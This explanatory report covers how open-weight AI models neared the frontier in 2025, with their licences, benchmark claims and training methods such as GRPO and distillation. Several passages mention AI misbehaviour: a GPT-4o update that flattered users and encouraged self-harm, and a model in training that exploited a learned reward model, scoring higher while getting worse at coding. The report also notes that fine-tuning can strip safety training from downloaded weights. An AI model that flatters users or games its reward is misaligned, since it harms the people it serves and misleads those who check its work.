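# How near-frontier AI reached open-weight models in 2025, and what it means for misuse and release restrictions

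## What open-weight models are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and offers access only through a website, app or programming interface that the developer or a partner runs. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight, and were among the 2025 releases that brought downloadable models within months of the frontier, meaning the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Once other people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer cannot monitor how they use those copies or switch them off, as the developer of a closed model can.

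### The weights, and what a copy allows

General-purpose AI models today are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the model's output. (Parameters is a slightly wider term that includes a few other learned numbers, but most people use the two words interchangeably.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the part of a model that holds the information it needs to give useful answers. The weights are stored as a file. The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and its file takes up about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap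 memory stick.

Someone with that file and a suitable machine can run the model on their own hardware, which customers of a closed service cannot do. Patient notes or bank records then never travel to the developer, a privacy benefit that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) highlights for fields such as healthcare and finance. The holder can also change the model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but within limits they set.

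A copy of an open-weight model also stays usable for as long as its holder keeps it, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this harms science because nobody can repeat an experiment on a withdrawn model. Finally, the holder can share the file on a public website or copy it from one computer to another, whether or not the developer approves.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members who run models themselves wanted control over where the model runs, where their data goes and whether the model changes from month to month. They saw commercial services as opaque, unstable and intrusive. They also liked being able to remove a model's safety training, an ability that most writing on the risks of open models treats as the central danger. However, the largest models need expensive hardware and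 some skill to run, so not everyone who downloads one can use it.

### Open-weight is not the same as open source

Newspapers and developers often call all downloadable models "open source". For most of them the label is wrong, at least by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the body that has long maintained the accepted definition of open source software. Its definition for AI, which it published in 2024, starts from the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply more than the parameters: the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. (The data itself can stay private where the developer cannot share it, provided that the description is complete.)

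Someone with only a model's weights can run and modify it, but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on. Outsiders therefore have trouble detecting contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, which inflates test scores.

A permissive licence does not close this gap. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use, modification and resale with almost no conditions, but it describes their training data in one short paragraph. The Open Source Initiative makes the general point in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that an approved licence on the weights does not by itself make a model open source AI. Meta calls its Llama models open source, although it restricts their use and does not release their training data or training code. It told TIME in 2024 that no single definition of open source AI exists and that the older definitions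 do not fit today's models.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels in a non-binding document. "Open source AI with open data" and "open source AI" both require training code, but only the first requires the full training data to be public. "Open weights AI" covers weights and the code to run them under an open source licence, and "weights available AI" covers the same things under a licence that restricts use. Llama would be "weights available AI" under this scheme. Bengio and colleagues follow the more common, looser usage, which counts any model with publicly downloadable weights as open-weight, whatever its licence.

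*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of open-model downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from more than 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures don't show how many fully open models developers were still producing, because they count only downloads.

### Three places where the same model can run

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. The developer may offer the model through its own service, where it works much like a closed model because the developer receives the prompts, can filter them and can close accounts.

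A customer can also go to a third-party host, a company that has downloaded the weights and sells access to the model. For this reason, *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's website, distinguishes a model's "developer" from its "provider". It gives Meta as an example of a firm that only develops models and Deep Infra as one that only provides models made by others. The host receives the customer's prompts, and by default the developer sees nothing. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can use the same model through another. Kapoor and colleagues note that hosts at least know which models they are serving, so a developer could work with them on monitoring.

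Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware the user owns or rents, with no provider able to monitor or cut off its use. The hardware can be a laptop or a rented machine in a data centre on which the user installs the model.

Much confusion comes from treating a model's weights and the developer's app as the same thing. If the developer's chat app stores conversations abroad, that doesn't mean a hospital running the same weights on its own server does too. Similarly, a reviewer may encounter safety filters on the developer's website that are missing from a self-hosted copy.

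### How a developer builds a model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns general knowledge and language from an enormous body of text, and sometimes from images and sound. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training gpt-oss-120b took far less computing, but still required 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

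Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Open weights are both appealing and worrying in large part because anyone who downloads them gets the result of the expensive pretraining for free and can continue post-training at a small fraction of the original cost.

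Reasoning models are a product of newer post-training methods. They write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they write more. The gpt-oss models have a setting for how much they reason. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. The weights were the same at each setting, and the model used no outside tools. Writing more takes more time and computing power. Even the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per AIME problem on average. What a downloaded model can do therefore depends partly on how much computing power its owner can devote to each answer.

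Two further techniques determine what hardware a model needs. One is mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small sub-networks, or "experts". For every token, a router scores all 128, selects the four highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token. The amount of computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, but all the parameters have to be held in memory because the next token may use any of the experts.

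Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits, though this can lower quality. In the common 16-bit format, the parameters of gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes, more than any single H100 can hold. OpenAI stored the experts, which make up over 90% of the model, at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. OpenAI applied the quantization during post-training, so the model learned to work with the less precise numbers. Users can also quantize a model after downloading it.

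### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are protections trained into a model's parameters. The main one is a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with text on hazardous biology. System-level safeguards are those a host runs around a model: classifiers that check prompts and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and account bans.

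A model's weights do not include its system-level safeguards. A developer can publish its filters along with the model, but whoever runs the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI acknowledged this when it called its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card, its term for a fuller document, explaining that other people would build the systems. It also warned businesses that some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its products.

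Model-level safeguards come with the downloaded weights, but whoever downloads them can train the safeguards away. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. People also get around closed models' refusals with carefully written prompts, and several of the first experiments to remove safety training used closed developers' own fine-tuning services. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice, fix the weakness and close the account.

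### Release goes one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing the risks of open-weight models. This view deserves some attention because Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.

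Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but nobody who had the old one would have had to install it.

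Access to open weights can be partly restricted. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant obstacle for casual wrongdoers but not for determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Limiting a release to approved people has a poor record. Meta tried it with the first LLaMA in March 2023, and soon almost anyone could get the weights.

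Releasing weights can still be justified, because withholding them has drawbacks for research, privacy and competition, and most models are too weak to do serious harm. But irreversibility makes the decision harder to get right, because a company must judge in advance what strangers could do with the model after modifying it, and can't correct a mistake later. Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and models. Bengio and colleagues see the sense in this but warn that each release can look acceptable next to the one before it while the total risk climbs.

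### The position before 2025

Because the release of a model's weights can't be undone, it also matters how long open-weight models take to match the performance of closed ones. During this lag, governments and defenders can study a new capability before it becomes permanently available. The research organisation Epoch AI compared hundreds of models released since 2018 and estimated that the lag was about a year in late 2024. TIME gave the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the lag ranged from about 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

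By October 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by around three months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its estimates. The change raises these questions. How fast did frontier capability spread to models that anyone can download, and do different measures of this agree? How did it affect people choosing between a hosted model and one they run themselves? How did it affect misuse, and the power of governments and developers to restrict a release?

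## The models released in 2025 and their licences

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. For the rest of the year, developers released a new open-weight model every month or two, usually with a launch page where they compared its scores with those of well-known closed models. These are eleven of the main releases, with the sizes, licences and comparisons their developers gave at the time.

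| Released in 2025 | Model | Developer | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Licence | Closed models in the launch comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 / 37 | MIT | OpenAI's o1 |
| 5 April | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400 / 17 | Llama 4 community licence | OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 29 April | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235 / 22 | Apache 2.0 | o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 |
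| 28 May | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 671 / 37 | MIT | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1,000 / 32 | Modified MIT | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | 355 / 32 | MIT | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |
| 5 August | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 / 5 | Apache 2.0 | o4-mini, o3 |
| 30 September | GLM-4.6 | Z.AI | 355 / 32 | MIT | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 |
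| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,000 / 32 | Modified MIT | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 1 December | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 671 / 37 | MIT | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| 2 December | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 / 41 | Apache 2.0 | None (Mistral used open-weight rivals) |

All eleven use the mixture-of-experts design. Eight of them come from four Chinese companies. That was new: until then, the open model that people held up against the closed ones was almost always one of Meta's Llamas, as Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls. (Nathan Lambert works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2.)

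Most of the closed models in the last column were recent. The full version of the model compared with R1 had been out for about six weeks. Moonshot compared K2 Thinking with GPT-5, released three months earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than six weeks earlier.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and put the weights, a technical paper and a cheap hosted version online the same day.

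The claim rests on a table in the paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave 21 scores for R1 and, for 11 of those, a score for the version of o1 dated 17 December. They measured R1 themselves. They did not measure o1, because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China, so they copied its figures from OpenAI's reports. That is presumably why ten are missing. Some of the scores, all in percent except the Codeforces rating:

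| Benchmark | Task | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
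| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Several of the leads are tiny. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. "On par" is a fair description of the results in mathematics and most of the programming, but not on SimpleQA, where o1 answered about 50% more questions correctly.

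Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, may also have inflated R1's scores. Guo and colleagues removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected. Discussions of the 2024 AIME problems could also be in the data, because the exam took place in February 2024 and the data for R1's base model runs to July. A Chinese olympiad held after that cut-off is a cleaner test. R1 scored 78.8% on it and o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, scored 67.6%, but there is no figure for o1.

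Some early outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Gemini model, after the site adjusted for length and formatting. The paper also acknowledges that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, did worse when a prompt included worked examples, and had improved little on its predecessor at software engineering.

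DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1. It reported that the 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, against 63.6% for o1-mini. Far more people could run a model of that size than could run R1.

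### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI had released the weights of some speech and image models, but no language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after testing whether someone could fine-tune the larger one for dangerous purposes. It described gpt-oss-120b as close in performance to o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model it had released in April, and gpt-oss-20b as similar to the older o3-mini.

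OpenAI could run both models itself, which gives this comparison an advantage over DeepSeek's. On the 2025 AIME, with tools allowed, it reported 97.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 99.5% for o4-mini. On GPQA Diamond, without tools, they scored 80.1% and 81.4%. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, where gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and o4-mini 68.1%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b did better, with 57.6% against 50.1%. Both models did poorly on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-120b scored 16.8% and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI attributed this to size, since a smaller model can store fewer facts.

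OpenAI had better models than o4-mini. The larger o3, released on the same day in April, beat gpt-oss-120b on most of the tests in the launch material, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. So gpt-oss was near the frontier in the sense that it was a few months behind on reasoning tests, and OpenAI knew when it published the weights that a better closed model was about to appear. The release is weak evidence about how quickly other companies can catch up, because OpenAI already knew how to train o4-mini and chose how far its open models would trail its closed ones.

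### Gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's strongest school students six problems over two days. Each answer is a full proof worth up to seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

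On 27 November DeepSeek published an open-weight model at the same level, DeepSeekMath-V2, which specialises in writing proofs and has an Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek reported that it too solved five of the six problems. Four days later the company released DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2 that reasons at greater length, under the MIT licence. DeepSeek reported that this model also scored 35 points, and that it reached gold level at the year's International Olympiad in Informatics.

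The open results came a little over four months after the closed ones, but the two are not quite equivalent. The July models worked on fresh problems within the students' time limits. By November the problems and many solutions had been on the web for months, and the announcement came from DeepSeek alone. DeepSeekMath-V2 also needed a great deal of computing to reach its score. For each problem it wrote 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the most promising for up to 16 rounds. Someone who downloads the model and asks it once for a proof should expect weaker results.

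The gold-level models of July were private. In August Google gave its subscribers a faster version that reached only bronze standard in the company's own tests. OpenAI said it would not release a gold-level model for several months. DeepSeek, by contrast, put its model's full weights online on the day it announced its result.

### How developers choose their launch scores

Launch documents are good evidence for dates, sizes and licences, but much weaker evidence for how far one model was behind another, because in all three cases the developer chose the tests, the rival models and the settings.

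Llama 4 is the best-known example of an advertised score that didn't apply to the released model. Meta advertised a very high Chatbot Arena score for Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

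Most of the problems are more ordinary than that. In its model card for the September 2025 update of Kimi K2, Moonshot AI put an asterisk on rival scores that it had taken from other companies' reports or public leaderboards, and ran the rest itself. A single row can therefore mix two test set-ups. Z.AI's card for *GLM-5.3*, from August 2026, has long footnotes on such choices. For the "2h" and "6h" results on one test of writing software exploits, Z.AI adjusted the times for how fast each model produces tokens, so that slow models are not penalised. It did this for its own model and two Chinese rivals. The Italian software firm noze points out in its review of the release, *GLM-5.3*, that the scores for the American models in the same row came from elsewhere.

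Lambert adds that developers can tune a model towards public tests, intentionally or not, and mentions many such complaints about Alibaba's Qwen3.5. He thinks the leading American laboratories have a better sense of which abilities matter in practice. He also dislikes averages across many tests, because they can hide one very bad result.

Developers sometimes disclose their models' weaknesses, and these disclosures deserve more weight than their favourable claims. Z.AI said at the launch of GLM-4.6 that it still trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at coding. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 paper that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening because closed models had begun to improve faster. It also wrote that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models. DeepSeek announced scores level with GPT-5 in the same month.

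### What the licences allow

Five of the eleven models in the table have the MIT licence, a short text that programmers have used for decades. The licence file that Z.AI published with *GLM-5.2* in 2026 is a typical copy. Anyone may use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the material free of charge. They must include the copyright notice and licence text with any copy, and accept that there is no warranty. The licence doesn't forbid any particular uses or limit the size of the user. A company can build a paid product on an MIT model and keep its changes secret.

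Apache 2.0 gives users much the same freedom as the MIT licence but adds a few conditions. People who pass on a modified version must state that they changed the files and keep the existing notices, and they get no right to the developer's trademarks. Apache 2.0 appeals to companies mainly because it includes an explicit patent licence, which the MIT text lacks. Contributors let users use any of their patents that the work relies on, but a user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that right. OpenAI also attached a brief usage policy to gpt-oss, in effect asking users to obey the law.

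Both licences were written for software. The newsletter Interconnects prefers OpenMDW, a newer licence written for model weights and data, which the chipmaker Nvidia committed to in 2026.

Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in the catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, adds one condition. Any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface, even if it runs on a modified version of the model. The condition does not require payment or permission, and nearly every user falls below the thresholds. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* entry also lists K2 Thinking under this licence. According to the entry, Moonshot released the code for its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but not for the whole training process.

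Meta's community licence for Llama 4 is much more restrictive. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse. Everyone else must display "Built with Llama", follow a list of forbidden uses, and pass the same terms on. Anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta also withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Because all the Llama 4 models are multimodal, they could not lawfully build on any of them, although they could use products that others had built.

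These terms can carry over to derived models. According to the model card for DeepSeek's small distilled models, four derive from Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and two from Llama models under Meta's licences. A business that wanted the freedom of R1's MIT licence therefore had to check which distilled model it was downloading.

### Permission to train on R1's outputs

Many developers of closed models, including OpenAI, have terms that forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competitor. DeepSeek allowed this for R1, and said so in two places.

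In the model card, DeepSeek says the MIT licence covers commercial use, modifications and derivative works, "including, but not limited to, distillation for training other LLMs" (large language models). The standard MIT text doesn't mention a model's outputs, so this sentence removed a doubt that a cautious lawyer might have had. In the launch announcement, DeepSeek also allowed customers of its hosted service to use the service's answers for fine-tuning and distillation, even if they never downloaded the model.

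R1's MIT licence was a smaller change than it appeared. DeepSeek's own earlier model licence was based on OpenRAIL, a family of licences that permit most uses but list forbidden ones. In its FAQ about that licence, DeepSeek already told developers that they could distil its models for any lawful purpose. The move to MIT removed the list of forbidden uses and replaced an unfamiliar text with one that company lawyers already know. DeepSeek's *LICENSE* file on Hugging Face dates from the day of R1's release.

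Interconnects credits R1 with starting a trend in 2025, when many developers, most of them Chinese, adopted the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. The table is consistent with that account. Z.AI, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI all chose one of these licences, although nothing shows that OpenAI did so because of DeepSeek.

### The licences since 2025

In 2026 American developers adopted more permissive licences, while several Chinese companies began to put conditions on their largest models. Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, according to Interconnects, and the Canadian company Cohere did the same with Command A+, after years of licences that barred commercial use. The Chinese company Z.AI still used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI summary.

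Moonshot went furthest with Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the company had stopped calling its licence "modified MIT". The licence file for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* defines "Model as a Service" as selling others access to a model in a way that lets them control the inputs, the settings or the training data. A company that runs such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceed $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The licence keeps the rule about displaying the model's name. Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, or to anyone who reaches K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

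The $20 million refers to the whole group's revenue from any source. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open models no longer want everyone to use them free", 2026) gives two examples. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it earns anything from K3.

Commentators disagree about how many firms this threshold catches. The blog Interconnected calls it "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over it. Huxiu points to SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, with revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Both can be right, since the big American platforms are far above the threshold and many small hosts are below it. Most of the potential revenue is with the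 big platforms. *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3. Those talks were at an early stage in late August.

Moonshot has since published the weights of a successor to K2, K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times K2's total, with about 104 billion active. Most users can use a model that large only through a host, so a licence that charges hosts affects them even though it leaves private use free.

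Other Chinese developers have tried similar approaches. According to Huxiu, Alibaba restricts its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but keeps the 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. MiniMax banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model, then relaxed the terms for M3, which requires an agreement only above $20 million in revenue. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the MIT licence and instead raised peak-hour prices for its own hosted service by 350%.

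Z.AI's condition for GLM-5.3, released on 25 August 2026, is about security instead of money. noze reports that the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word, except that a hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over 12 months must pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The company had said that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected, so some caution is understandable, but the clause applies to only a handful of very large companies, and everyone else can download and run the model without a review.

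## How the open models were trained: methods, replications and distillation

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and its September 2024 preview showed how much long chains of thought could improve a model's mathematics. Rivals then knew that the result was achievable and roughly which methods to try. DeepSeek had already published a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, and by December it had a strong pretrained model, V3-Base, to use it on. It released R1 four months after OpenAI's preview, with a paper describing a training method that others could follow.

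### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

DeepSeek calls the algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It first used GRPO on V3-Base to make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that had no worked examples to imitate. In each training step, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program then scored every answer. In mathematics, it gave 1 if the final result matched the known one and 0 otherwise. In programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. A second score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but the program did not judge the reasoning itself.

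The next step compares each answer with the others to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the two wrong answers less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

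If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. DeepSeek makes this point about V3-Base, whose pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. The model could therefore produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

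The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so training keeps two sets of model weights in memory rather than three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This lowered the cost of training, but GRPO was probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

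The choice of reward may have mattered more. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. This happened when DeepSeek used a network to score helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Automatic checks are harder to fool, but they exist only for some kinds of work. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it could not easily check them, and it used reinforcement learning only briefly for tasks such as writing. R1's launch scores fit this pattern, since they were level with o1's in competition mathematics and well behind in recalling facts.

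### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems at the start of training. By the end, 10,400 steps later, it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its answers became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as the model began rechecking its work.

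DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that emerged without instruction, which is broadly fair. However, it doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which it says made scores and answer lengths jump. The sharpest rise in the use of "wait" came after step 8,000, so the longer limit may account for part of that rise.

R1-Zero's output mixed Chinese and English and was often hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek had V3 and human annotators rewrite some of that output into a few thousand readable chains of thought, then fine-tuned V3-Base on them. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. From the resulting model, it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only those with correct answers, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set, then ran a second round of reinforcement learning on both checkable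 problems and general helpfulness and safety.

This extra work barely changed the AIME score, which rose from 77.9% to 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero (71.5% against 75.8%). But the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges answers to everyday requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Most of R1's ability in mathematics was therefore already present after the simplest stage, which other developers could most easily copy.

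### What the reported cost leaves out

DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. The figure covers 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1.

It excludes salaries, earlier trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the pretraining of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which used far more computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its figure for o1 is ten times higher, but it calls that figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Epoch AI also considers many of the claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

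The $294,000 is best understood as the cost of adding reasoning to an already pretrained model. This low cost helps explain why reasoning spread so quickly, because a company that had already paid for a good base model could afford to try the method.

### Passing reasoning on to smaller models

A developer could also skip reinforcement learning and use distillation, which meant fine-tuning a model on reasoning that a stronger one had generated. DeepSeek made its six small models this way, using the 800,000 examples from R1's training. It also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that distillation worked better at that size.

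In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to train a reasoning model on as little data as possible. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a closed Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and answer for each one. After removing faulty items, they dropped any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they selected a varied set of 1,000 examples, favouring those with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

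Their results can be set beside those of two other models of the same size, and of the two teachers. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting point) | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
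| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (teacher of s1-32B) | – | 60.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher of the other two) | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

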